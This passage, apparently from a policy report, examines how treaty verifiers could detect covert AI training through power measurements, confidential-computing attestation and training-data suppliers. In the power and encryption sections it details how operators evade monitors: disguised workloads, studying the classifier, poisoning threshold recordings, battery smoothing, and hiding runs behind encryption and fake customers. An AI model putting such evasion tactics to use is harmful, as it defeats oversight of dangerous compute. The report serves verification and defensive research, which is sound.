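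Outside meters can also detect the extra power that a disguise uses elsewhere in the computer. Rahman and Tajdari plugged one desktop computer into a smart plug and compared the plug's readings with those from the chip's own sensors. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer drew 68–80 watts. Under several of the disguises, it drew 180–230 watts because they kept the main processor busy. The chip's sensors did not record this increase.

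### Recognising training or matching declared work

A verifier can use power readings either to recognise training or to check that the readings match the declared work. To recognise training, it runs examples of permitted and forbidden work, including any disguises it can anticipate, on its own chips and trains a program called a classifier on the power readings. The classifier then has to work on the operator's chips and on disguises nobody anticipated.

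The verifier checks for a match by recording the power draw of the declared work on the operator's own chips and investigating anything that departs from the recordings. It needs no examples of disguised training, but its recordings must cover everything the operator is allowed to do. Baker and colleagues suggest a mixture, in which the verifier records permitted work on its own hardware.

Three of the four main studies of 2026 try to recognise training. The fourth, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, checks whether the GPU's supply current matches the declared workload.

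| Study | Measurement | Data | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, June | Nine of the chip's own readings, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 43% caught |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, September | Current into one H200, 10 million times a second | 930 five-second recordings, plus 680 of disguised training | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an extra test |
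| Kimpson and colleagues, October | Power of a whole site, 20 times a second | Simulated | At least 96% of training caught in five minutes, with 1% false alarms | 27% caught in five minutes, 87% in a day |
| *Verifying Declared AI Workloads*, November | Current into one H200, 200,000 times a second | 23.4 hours of recordings | All 188 hidden episodes caught, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of five-second windows caught |

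The percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies used different disguises and different lengths of recording.

### Recognising training on a single chip

Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier against disguised training over five rounds. In each round, they designed disguises to defeat the current version and then retrained it on them. The retrained classifier caught every disguise it had been trained on. On unfamiliar ones it averaged 95%, but that fell to between 43% and 87% when the designer had been able to study the classifier. A verifier should therefore keep its classifier secret. Training spread over several chips was harder to hide. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of it, although the largest test used only eight chips.

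Gargiulo and Kulp found that training is easiest to recognise when a chip updates the weights, because the chip is mostly waiting for memory and draws less current. Their four disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%, which would lengthen the 97-day run in the running example to between 135 and 316 days. They detected three of the four at least 99% of the time, even when the classifier had not been trained on them. In both studies, the disguise that was hardest to detect applied only to a type of fine-tuning that changes a small part of the model, so it would be of little use for pretraining.

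False alarms are a larger practical problem. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training. If it had the same error rate on the 70,000 chips doing genuine inference in the running example, it would wrongly flag about 2,100 of them at any moment. A secret training run on 30,000 chips would still stand out, but a run on 1,000 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, might not unless the verifier checked whether the same chips kept being flagged.

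There is also evidence that these classifiers transfer poorly. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference examples included only reading prompts, not writing replies. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads* applied two published versions of their classifier to new recordings from the same type of chip. One version caught all three hidden training runs but also labelled every recording of prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of the prompt reading but missed one hidden run completely. A verifier therefore cannot assume 97% accuracy at a new site without testing the classifier there.

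### Finding a training run in a site's total power

A site's total power is harder to interpret because the length of a training step drifts. Overheating or a congested network can slow training for hours. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a simple test for a cycle of fixed length detected 98% of steady runs but only 59% of runs whose step length drifted slightly.

They therefore used a technique engineers developed to track a drifting tone in sonar recordings. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency in each piece. It then looks for the strongest variation whose frequency changes only gradually from one piece to the next. This detected at least 96% of training runs, however much the cycle drifted.

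The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A facilities engineer would therefore not see the cycle in a building's ordinary power log, which has perhaps one reading a minute.

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in total, and the method still caught at least 95% of five-minute windows in 43 of them. The strongest disguise they found hid 73% of windows without slowing the chips. However, in a test on a very small model of 30 million weights, training with it took 93% more compute to learn as much, or 81% more after they tuned the settings. At 93%, the run in the running example would take 187 days instead of 97. Nobody has measured this extra compute on a large model.

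A verifier has many chances to detect a run that lasts for months, but checking repeatedly also raises the risk of a false alarm. With a 1% false-alarm rate in each five-minute window, an honest site would trigger about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues instead combined the evidence from successive windows, aiming to keep the chance of ever accusing an honest site at 0.1%. Against the strongest disguise, this test caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would not have caught most of the rest, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence was not growing at all.

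All of these results come from simulation, because companies do not publish detailed power readings from whole data centres. The training half of the model is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference half themselves and have not checked it against a real service. They could not test the method on one chip instead, because a single A100 has no other chips to wait for, so the cycle changes its power by only about 0.4%.

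The simulated training run also accounted for 90% of the site's computing load, compared with 30% in the running example. Detection remained perfect when the run's share fell to 20%, but smaller training runs replaced the lost load instead of inference.

### Checking for a match with declared work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads* used a small model with 168 million weights on one H200. The declared work was reading prompts, writing replies and sitting idle. The study trained a detector only on recordings of these three activities, then set an alarm threshold using separate recordings. The alarm went off when three out of five consecutive windows looked unlike the declared work.

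On the test day, the researchers hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, inside declared inference. The detector caught all of them, typically within three seconds, although it had never been given an example of training.

The single false alarm in 8.8 hours is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. The less than half an hour of declared inference in the test produced no false alarms, but with so little data the true rate during inference could be as high as six an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 an hour across the running example's 100,000 chips. The verifier would have to combine alarms from many chips before sending anyone to investigate, and the study did not test how to do that.

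The method also depends on faithful recordings of the declared activities. If the verifier forgets to record one of them, the failure is usually obvious. When idle time was left out, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Failures that go unnoticed are more dangerous. In one case, idle time was missing from the detector's training but present in the recordings used to set the threshold. This raised the threshold so far that the detector missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

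An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by training a model while the verifier makes its recordings. When training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the threshold, the detector no longer caught the hidden run that was hardest to detect. The verifier should therefore supervise the recording. It should also spread the recording over several days, because when the recordings of replies came from a single session, the detector falsely flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

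It should also test the finished detector on work it knows is training. In the first silent failure, the detector flagged only 0.17% of such work, so this test would have exposed the problem at once. The test would not have exposed the sabotage, because the detector still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training and missed only better-hidden training. The test work therefore has to be about as well hidden as anything the operator might run.

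Matching works best for a service that runs a few models in predictable ways. A commercial cloud would have to record every program its customers might run. Recognising training also does not help at a cloud that rents chips for training, since training is already part of its declared work.

### Telling scientific work from AI training

Scientific supercomputers need separate treatment because their ordinary work can also make power use rise and fall in a regular cycle. A climate simulation advances in short time steps, and its chips usually have to exchange data between steps. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five kinds of load that do not train a model, including a non-AI program with a training-like cycle and the regular switching of a chip's power controls. Three classifiers labelled all five as training at least 97% of the time. A regular cycle at a supercomputer is therefore a reason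 to check the job records, but not evidence of AI training.

Readings from individual chips may do better. Rahman and Tajdari included 65 runs of scientific computing, such as simulations of bodies moving under gravity. Their first classifier caught only 18–27% of training that imitated scientific work or cryptocurrency mining, but it caught 99% after they retrained it on other disguises. However, their runs used at most eight chips, and the non-AI programs that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded were small routines such as sorting numbers. None of these studies tested a full climate model running on thousands of chips.

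Baker and colleagues list several ways to verify non-AI work without relying on power at all.

| Option | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Move the work to processors that are not specialised for AI | It may run much more slowly |
| Do the task with a neural network, and verify it as AI work | The site then has a reason to train models |
| Rerun samples of the work | The verifier needs a secure machine and saved results |
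| Classify the work from its code, its data traffic or the cluster's design | A disguised program may pass |
| Let inspectors look at the work directly | Suitable only for work that is not secret |

Rerunning samples looks most useful for climate or physics simulations. These programs save their state at intervals, so the verifier can pick a saved state at random, rerun the program from there and check whether it reaches the next saved state. For work that screens many items, such as possible drugs, the verifier can repeat the analysis on a random sample.

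The verifier should rerun short stretches and allow for small differences, because a weather simulation magnifies tiny rounding errors. It should also time each rerun, since an operator could perform a real simulation and exaggerate how long it took. To prevent the operator from presenting old results as new, Baker and colleagues suggest making the output depend on a number that the verifier supplies. In a simulation, that number could determine a tiny change to the starting conditions.

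### Why total energy is a weak limit on hidden computing

Instead of looking for a pattern, a verifier might add up the energy a cluster used and ask how much computing it could have paid for. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined this idea with measurements on A100 chips. They write the total energy as

energy = (declared operations × energy per operation) + (hidden operations × energy per operation) + overhead.

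The energy per operation varies widely. It changed by a factor of 13.5 between number formats, and almost doubled depending on the numbers the chip was multiplying. Idle power also ranged from 63 to 96 watts. To avoid accusing honest operators, a verifier has to accept any total up to the most energy the declared work could have used. If the work actually used less, the difference could have powered hidden computing.

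The study reports the largest amount of hidden computing that the meter readings cannot rule out, as a share of the chip's peak capacity in the declared number format.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden computing it cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | Up to 116% |
| The same, and that hidden work uses 16-bit numbers | Up to 66% |
| The same, and it can rerun the declared work at a known chip speed | Up to 23% |
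| All the study's conditions, including that hidden work resembles the AI workloads it measured | Up to 5.9% |

The top figure exceeds 100% because hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work. These figures are upper limits that assume every condition favours the operator at once. In practice, Kimpson and colleagues hid 41%, using 8-bit integers, a format that would suit rollouts better than pretraining.

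The secret training in the running example uses 12% of the cluster's peak capacity, because it runs on 30% of the chips at 40% utilisation. Measuring total energy would rule this out only under the study's strictest assumptions. If the 5.9% limit applied to H100s, an operator could stay within it and still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 198 days. The study's figures for rerunning also depend on knowing the chip's clock speed, which no outside device can yet measure reliably enough. The study does not extend the calculation from one chip to a whole data centre.

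Power meters are much better at showing whether chips are busy at all. Baker and colleagues suggest using electricity meters on each server to count active chip-hours rather than to estimate the number of operations. An A100 at full load draws about 370 watts, roughly four to six times its idle power. If an operator falsely lists 30,000 chips as idle or broken, meter readings can therefore show that they are running, even if nobody knows what they are computing. This check doesn't help if the operator says the chips are busy with customers' work.

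### Smoothed power, permitted training and rollouts

Batteries or other energy storage can smooth out the power swings from training before they reach the building's meter. They would not slow the training, but the operator would have to pay for the equipment, the wear and the lost energy. A data centre may also install storage because grid operators want large sites to avoid sudden swings in demand, so finding it is not evidence of cheating. The verifier can place a second meter between the storage and the chips, or measure the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, the verifier has to put the meter there too.

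Power measurements may also miss training that does not keep all its chips in step. In a system like Decoupled DiLoCo, each group of chips could have its own rhythm and need not pause when the others do. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated a run with an irregular, drifting cycle, their three classifiers detected between 47% and 100% of it.

An agreement may also allow small training runs, as the MIRI draft does with approval. A site meter would then detect a training cycle during every lawful run. To tell whether a run was too large, the verifier would need to know how much computing it used, and total energy gives only a rough estimate of that. The verifier would have to compare the meter's readings with the approved start and end dates and ask about any training outside them.

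Reinforcement learning, which none of the four studies tested, may be the hardest case. A classifier would probably label rollouts as inference, and a detector that has learned the declared model's normal work might well accept them as a match. At best, power readings would reveal the smaller group of chips that updates the weights. If those chips were at another site, a meter at the declared site would record only inference, and the verifier would have to work out from the traffic whether real customers had requested it.

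## Checking workloads that encryption hides from the operator

High power use can be a sign that chips are training a model, but an administrator can often find out for certain within minutes by logging in and reading the program. Confidential computing prevents this by using features in processors and AI chips that shield a workload while it runs, so that the machine's owner cannot read it. Cloud customers use it to protect private data and model weights from the company they rent from. An operator could also use it to keep its own administrators from learning what a cluster is doing.

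### How a protected job starts

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system that combines Intel processors with Nvidia's AI chips. A job on such a system starts in four steps.

1. The cloud company starts a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that runs on part of a physical server. Normally the software that manages virtual machines can read their memory. Here the processor encrypts that memory with keys that the managing software never holds.
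2. The AI chip starts in a protected mode. From then on, the system encrypts everything that passes between the chip and the processor.
3. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement that includes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Anyone can trace the signature back to the manufacturer.
4. The customer, who may be on another continent, compares the fingerprint with the expected one. If the signatures and the fingerprint are correct, the chip releases the keys for its encrypted link, and the customer can safely send the keys that unlock the model and data.

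A hardware firewall blocks access to the AI chip's own memory without encrypting each byte, which is one reason calculations on the chip run at almost full speed (Yin and Wang, 2026, *The Serialized Bridge*).

The encryption is meant to protect the customer from the cloud company's administrators, other customers, and anyone who can touch the server. It does not protect against whoever writes the software or holds the keys. Data leaves the protected area when a program saves it to disk or sends it to another server, so the customer's software has to encrypt it first.

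### Support for many chips and the slowdown

Nvidia's Hopper generation handles several chips by giving one customer all the connected chips and treating the links between them as private. The newer Blackwell chips can encrypt those links. Yin and Wang divided an eight-chip Blackwell server into protected groups, which can contain one, two, four or eight chips. The hardware is already on the market. Google Cloud documents protected machines with H100s, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

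Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran the same jobs with and without protection on a server with eight Blackwell B200 chips.

| Job | Chips | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, well configured | 1 | Under 1% |
| Inference, well configured | 4 | About 1.5% |
| Inference, well configured | 8 | About 3% |
| Inference with unmodified software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Training in 16-bit arithmetic | 8 | 10–13% |
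| Training in 8-bit arithmetic | 8 | 24% |

Yin and Wang measured inference performance losses of 13–27% on Blackwell B300 chips before any adjustments. The serving software was designed to run many small transfers between processor and chip at the same time, but in protected mode they queue. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss in one common kind of inference, so the inference penalty is mostly a software problem. Training slows because the traffic between chips is encrypted, and Asad and Grunseid do not expect software to remove that penalty.

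A 13% slowdown would extend the example's 97-day run to 110 days. The actual slowdown would probably be larger, because the 30,000 secret chips fill 3,750 eight-chip servers and neither study measured training across servers. Chips in different servers normally exchange data almost directly through their network adapters. Protected mode blocks this shortcut, so the data has to pass through the main processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes (80 gigabits) a second on the encrypted path between processor and chip, less than half the speed of each chip's network link on the Alps supercomputer. A newer standard could restore the shortcut, but the system they tested does not yet support it.

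Methods such as DiLoCo would reduce the slowdown from these links, and reinforcement learning rollouts would avoid most of it. An operator could therefore encrypt rollouts and lose a few percent of their speed, but nobody has published how much encryption would slow a large pretraining run.

### What cluster staff can still see

Yin and Wang note that even with protection switched on, the owner's software starts the virtual machines, assigns chips to them and manages the links between chips. The owner's staff therefore cannot see what a job contains, but they can still see its size and timing.

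| Information | Can cluster staff still see it? |
|---|---|
| Code | No |
| Training data and users' messages | No, if the software encrypts them before saving or sending them |
| Model weights | No, on the same condition |
| Detailed timing of programs on a chip | No, because protected mode switches off the usual tools |
| Chips reserved, and for how long | Yes |
| Power | Yes |
| Traffic between servers | Volume and timing only |
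| Storage | Amount and timing of writes only |
| Bills and payments | Yes |

The power test should still work on encrypted workloads. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption did not raise power draw but lengthened the part of each training step in which chips exchange data and usually draw less power. The rise and fall in power that the test measures might therefore become clearer, though neither study tested this.

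Encryption mainly affects platform administrators, reliability staff and storage staff among those who could believe the cover story until some event undermined it. Without encryption, an administrator could log in and see the name of a training program, a reliability engineer could find a training error in a log, and a storage engineer could recognise the files. Encryption would prevent them from looking inside the job to resolve their doubts, though they would still see the same warning signs from outside.

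Technicians, accountants and salespeople never read the workload, so encrypting it makes little difference to them. The engineers who write the training code see it unencrypted, so they cannot be deceived about it even when it is later encrypted.

Ordinary privacy measures at a commercial cloud already hide a customer's workload from staff nearly as well as encryption does. A customer that rents whole servers usually controls the logins, and the cloud company's rules keep its employees out. A curious administrator can break those rules, and a manager can waive them during an emergency, but neither can read a properly encrypted machine.

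The change is larger at a company that runs its own inference service, where administrators usually maintain the software and read its logs. If the company moved 30,000 chips into protected machines, those administrators would expect a reason. The company may have an innocent one, such as protecting its model weights from theft by its own staff, so encryption is weak evidence of cheating. Encrypting one hall but leaving identical servers in the next hall readable would be more suspicious, because a thief could take the same weights from either.

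A dishonest operator may not need encryption to hide a workload. It could withhold passwords instead, without slowing training or making faults harder to find. Encryption slows training by at least 10%, and engineers would have to trace run-wide faults without the tools that show what each chip is doing.

### When a customer deceives the cloud company

Suppose an honest cloud company rents thousands of protected chips to a customer that says it is serving a chatbot but is training a prohibited model. The company cannot read the encrypted work, but it can use know-your-customer checks, an idea borrowed from banking, to establish who owns the customer, who pays its bills and why it wants the service. The company can also add up the customer's GPU-hours and monitor traffic between servers, which is most of what Seferis and Fist's test for split runs requires.

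American law has begun to make cloud companies care who their customers are, but its purpose is export control. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, concluded that renting out computing power was not an export. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centres abroad could therefore rent advanced chips to Chinese companies that could not lawfully import them.

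A new rule narrowed this exception on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule is in force, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

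"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 FLOP but 39 days for one of 10^24. The threshold would catch a frontier run, but a customer could stay below it and still break the limit in the MIRI draft. The rule combines data centres that share work over a network, so a customer could not avoid the threshold by dividing a job among linked sites. A customer that rents separately from unrelated cloud companies might still stay below the threshold at each.

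Other measures deal with customer checks more directly:

- In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China with case-by-case review. The text in the Federal Register requires the recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures against unauthorised remote access. Applicants must also list remote users with ties to China and seven other places.
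- The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority to regulate remote access. It passed the House of Representatives in January and was awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).
- The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. The news agency IANS describes it in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

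BIS's earlier *AI Diffusion Rule*, from January 2025, came closer to what an AI agreement would need. In it, BIS warned cloud companies about helping customers outside a list of trusted countries train models whose weights were export-controlled. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule abolished the category of controlled weights that the warning relied on.

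Current measures mainly concern where a customer comes from. An American company that rented chips from an American cloud to break a treaty could pass all these checks. An agreement on AI training would need to require cloud companies to ask large customers what they are running. It would also need a way to test the answers when the work is encrypted.

### When the operator deceives its own staff

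An operator can hide its own training by posing as both the cloud company and the customer. A few knowing participants run the training on protected machines, while managers tell the administrators that the machines belong to a confidential client. The operator may also have written a know-your-customer file for this client. If a verifier asks what the machines are doing, the operator can say, as an honest cloud company would, that encryption prevents it from looking, even though someone inside the organisation holds the keys.

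The verifier should find out who controls the encryption keys. A genuine customer pays for protection so that it can check the attestations itself, and should be able to produce them along with records of when it released its keys. The verifier should contact the customer independently and ask for both. An accomplice could also supply them, so the verifier still needs to check the customer's payments and products.

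The most useful people to identify inside the operator's organisation are those who can change which software receives the keys. On a covert project, they either know about it or take instructions from someone who does. Records of key releases are useful even though the programs remain unreadable, because a synchronised training run may need keys for thousands of servers at once.

### Letting the verifier choose what must be attested

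In an ordinary cloud contract, the customer decides which software an attestation must show. An agreement could let the verifier decide instead. Encryption could then support an inspection, because the operator could prove which software was running without revealing its customers' messages or its model weights.

In the running example, the verifier might require all 12,500 servers to attest that they had loaded an approved inference program that cannot change a model's weights. To train on 3,750 of them, the operator would have to load a different program, and those servers could not produce the required attestation.

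For this to work, the verifier needs four things:

- **Readable source code.** The verifier has to examine the approved program and confirm that the code produces the fingerprint in the attestation.
- **Software that cannot load anything else.** An attestation describes what loaded at the start. A fingerprint of the Python interpreter, for example, would not show which script it went on to run.
- **Fresh statements.** Each request should include a new random number, so that the operator cannot present an old attestation.
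- **A complete count.** The chips that attest have to match a physical count, or the operator could train on chips that the verifier never asks about.

The approved program also has to work with any other checks. If it encrypts traffic before the traffic reaches a network tap, it would have to give the verifier's secure equipment a way to read what the tap records.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what attested workloads might prove to a treaty verifier, including that a training run stayed below a compute limit or did not use a prohibited dataset. Scher and Thiergart suggest fingerprinting a model's weights and code to show that a company trained, tested and released the same model. The verifier could repeat part of the declared training and compare the result to link the weights to it.

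*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) extends the idea to all published models. If each one matched a verified training run, a government could infer that a large unverified run was unlikely. This would be reassuring about companies that train models to sell them, but not about a state that kept its secret model inside one building, because there would be no published model to match. Attestation would also miss rollouts, because the approved inference program could generate them without being modified.

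Commercial services do not yet offer most of this. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google Cloud sells protected virtual machines and an attestation service, but that customers who use Gemini through Vertex AI, its hosted service, cannot get attested replies. Amazon has protected environments for ordinary processors, but its model service, Bedrock, does not offer attested inference either. A verifier could rent a protected machine today and test the method, but could not get proof from these services of which model produced an answer.

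### Trusting the chip maker and the owner

Attestation evidence is only as reliable as the manufacturer's signing system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies attestation to a much less contentious problem, notes that the strength of the evidence depends on how well the hardware works, how current the list of approved fingerprints is, and how much people trust the vendor.

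Rival governments may not trust the vendor. Intel and Nvidia are American, so a Chinese verifier inspecting an American cluster would have to believe that neither company would sign a false statement, even if the US government demanded one. An American verifier would have the same doubt about Chinese chips in China. Both have reason to worry because the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to other governments.

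The owner of the chips poses a separate problem because it possesses the hardware for years and may have a state's resources for tampering with it. Yin and Wang found that attestation does not cover the software that controls the links between B300 chips. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 of "severe security challenges" in relying on features inside AI chips. Asad and Grunseid measured only the overhead of the protection and did not test whether it withstands attacks.

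Baker and colleagues propose scanning chips to check that their physical layout matches the published design. They also want researchers to develop open designs for the security features, and chip makers to adopt those designs. Even with trustworthy system software, the verifier would need a reliable way to work out what a deliberately obscure program does. Governments might have to replace chips that they could not secure, which would be expensive for the owner of 100,000 H100s. Baker and colleagues still think that on-chip features could eventually leave smaller margins of error than the other methods.

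Estimates of how long this would take vary. In 2025, Scher and Thiergart considered model fingerprinting very close to ready, at one to four years away, though they were unsure whether existing chips could be made secure enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers the H100 the most relevant current chip, because the protection is on the AI chip itself, but concludes that treaty verification needs more research. The shorter estimates seem realistic for recording a fingerprint, but getting two hostile governments to believe it will probably take longer.

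A cloud company checking its customers has an easier task than a government checking a rival, because the customers rent the chips and cannot take them apart. The company could require anyone who rents thousands of protected chips to run an approved program and prove it through attestation. Attestation would be useful for this well before it was secure enough to use against a dishonest owner of the chips.

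## Tracing the training data and its suppliers

Encryption can hide training data from a cluster's staff, but not from whoever supplied it. Although a frontier model needs a huge amount of data, an operator could collect most of it without attracting attention, because the largest collections are among the easiest to explain. Some of the smallest collections, however, come from suppliers who know their customers by name.

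### How much space the data takes up

Suppose a pretraining run uses 15 trillion tokens of text. At about four bytes each, they fill 60 terabytes, and a 10-gigabit link delivers them in

60 × 10^12 bytes × 8 ÷ 10^10 bits a second = 48,000 seconds, or about 13 hours.

The inference service in the running example handles that much text for its users every five days. The operator could also spread the transfer over the 97 days of the secret run. The data would then arrive at 57 megabits a second, which many home connections can manage.

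Text volume also doesn't indicate the size of the training run. With approval, an operator could train a model of 11 billion weights on all 15 trillion tokens and stay just within the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The operator could also use the same files to train a prohibited model a hundred times larger.

Other kinds of data range from much smaller to much larger. Apart from the text, the quantities below are illustrative.

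| Data | Total size | Time on a 10-gigabit link |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens of text | 60 terabytes | 13 hours |
| A million books, as scanned pages | 150 terabytes | 33 hours |
| The same books, as text | 0.5 terabytes | 7 minutes |
| A billion images | 500 terabytes | 4.6 days |
| Ten million hours of high-definition video | 22,500 terabytes | 7 months |
| 200 million replies from another model, at 2,000 tokens each | 1.6 terabytes | 21 minutes |

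Only the video stands out, and even that is an unreliable sign. Developers can shrink video by lowering the resolution and dropping frames, and a model that works mainly with text may need very little. A genuine inference service may also receive a lot of video from its users. The verifier should ask questions if a site stores thousands of terabytes of video that none of the operator's products use.

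The training data may arrive on hard drives instead of over a network. Sixty terabytes fit on three 20-terabyte drives, which one person can carry in a bag. According to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), a story from the news agency AFP, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data. They reportedly planned to build AI models in Malaysian data centres that had advanced Nvidia chips. Malaysia said it was checking the reports, so the case remains an allegation, but it would not be technically difficult. Network taps at the edge of a site would miss such a delivery, so guards would have to record drives coming in as well as going out. A new drive would not look unusual, because drives in a data centre fail every week.

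### Websites and publishers

Website owners can detect someone collecting public text because their logs record visits by crawlers, the programs that download pages automatically. Cloudflare, an American company whose network carries more than 20% of the web, can compare these visits across many sites. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that 52% of crawler requests on Cloudflare's network were for AI training in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. SEOmator's *AI Bot Traffic by Country* (2026), which also uses Cloudflare's data, puts training at 43.6% of requests from AI bots in October. The two figures may not cover the same requests, so they are not good evidence that training's share fell.

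There is already so much crawling that one more crawler would not stand out. Its purpose is also hard to check, because Cloudflare classifies crawlers by what their operators declare. Weiss and colleagues attribute over 36% of crawler activity to programs that combine search, training and work for AI agents, and a website cannot tell which of these a given visit is for. Cloudflare has a commercial reason to stress the problem, since it sells tools for controlling crawlers, but a verifier reading the same logs would face the same difficulty.

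An operator that runs a search engine, or has a partner that does, has a believable reason to hold a copy of much of the web, because building a search index can justify a crawl of almost any size. Search Engine Journal reports that in a sample from October and November 2025, Google's crawler, which serves both search and AI training, reached 11.6% of web pages. OpenAI's training crawler reached 3.6%. Microsoft's Bingbot, which feeds a search engine, reached 2.6%, slightly more than the crawlers of Meta and Anthropic. An inference service with no search engine or search partner could explain fetching the pages its users ask about, but not systematically downloading whole sites.

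Publishers know more than websites do because they sign contracts. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, few enough for a verifier to ask about each one. The verifier would mainly want to know which rights the operator bought. An operator may need permission to quote news articles in its chatbot's answers, but permission to train on them would be odd if it declares no training. However, an operator that is already breaking a treaty may also break its licence by training on articles it paid only to quote.

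Scanning printed books is harder to hide because it involves booksellers, lorries and people turning pages. A million books, at half a megabyte of text each, would supply under 1% of the 15 trillion tokens, though their quality may make them more useful than that share suggests. A library or university could give an innocent reason for scanning them.

### People who write examples and grade answers

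Developers also pay people to write model answers and to judge which of several replies is best. The resulting data takes up almost no storage, but producing it is expensive and involves many outsiders. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, now has nearly $1 billion in annual revenue from AI training work, up from $550 million. Such firms hire lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates to grade what models write.

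A contractor who grades answers sees some of what an evaluator inside the AI company would see. If the answers are clearly better than those of any public model, the contractor has noticed something important but may not know which company is paying, although the labelling firm does. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that sales of training data are therefore much easier to police than access to chatbots, because a data firm has a handful of well-known customers and an AI company has millions. It calls for the United States to restrict sales of made-to-order training data to Chinese developers. American law already offers rewards of 10 to 30 percent to people who report breaches of the emergency-powers act on which such a rule would rest, and a few data firms each employ tens of thousands of contractors. A similar reward could help enforce a treaty if contractors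 had some way to learn who the customer was.

Sales to China show how much the firms know about their buyers. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk relays a Forbes report from August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. The figure is rough because it comes from two entrepreneurs in the business, who based it on market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* adds that the figure covers data services in general, with no separate estimate for reinforcement learning. The details of individual orders are more useful to a verifier than the total. Tencent, for instance, had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. A company that claims only to run finished models could say the finance data was for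 customer service, but it would struggle to justify buying data on self-improvement.

### Vendors of reinforcement-learning tasks

Developers buy many of the tasks they use in reinforcement learning. A vendor might build a copy of a spreadsheet program, ask the model to make a table of revenue by region, and supply a grader that compares the result with a correct table. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and task vendors for an Epoch AI newsletter, found that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A realistic copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. They also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments.

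These prices give a rough idea of how much a covert project would have to order. The start-up Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. The secret chips in the running example supply $140 million of computing in 97 days, enough for about 58,000 tasks. At $200 to $2,000 each, the tasks would cost between $12 million and $117 million. Barber and Denain report that contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter, so at the higher price the operator would need at least a dozen large contracts.

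Permitted training would explain very little of this. The MIRI draft allows 10^23 FLOP for further training. At the same spending per task, that is enough for about 60 tasks at 40% utilisation, or about 230 at 10%, which is more typical of generating rollouts. A developer could spend less on each task, but an order for thousands would still need an explanation.

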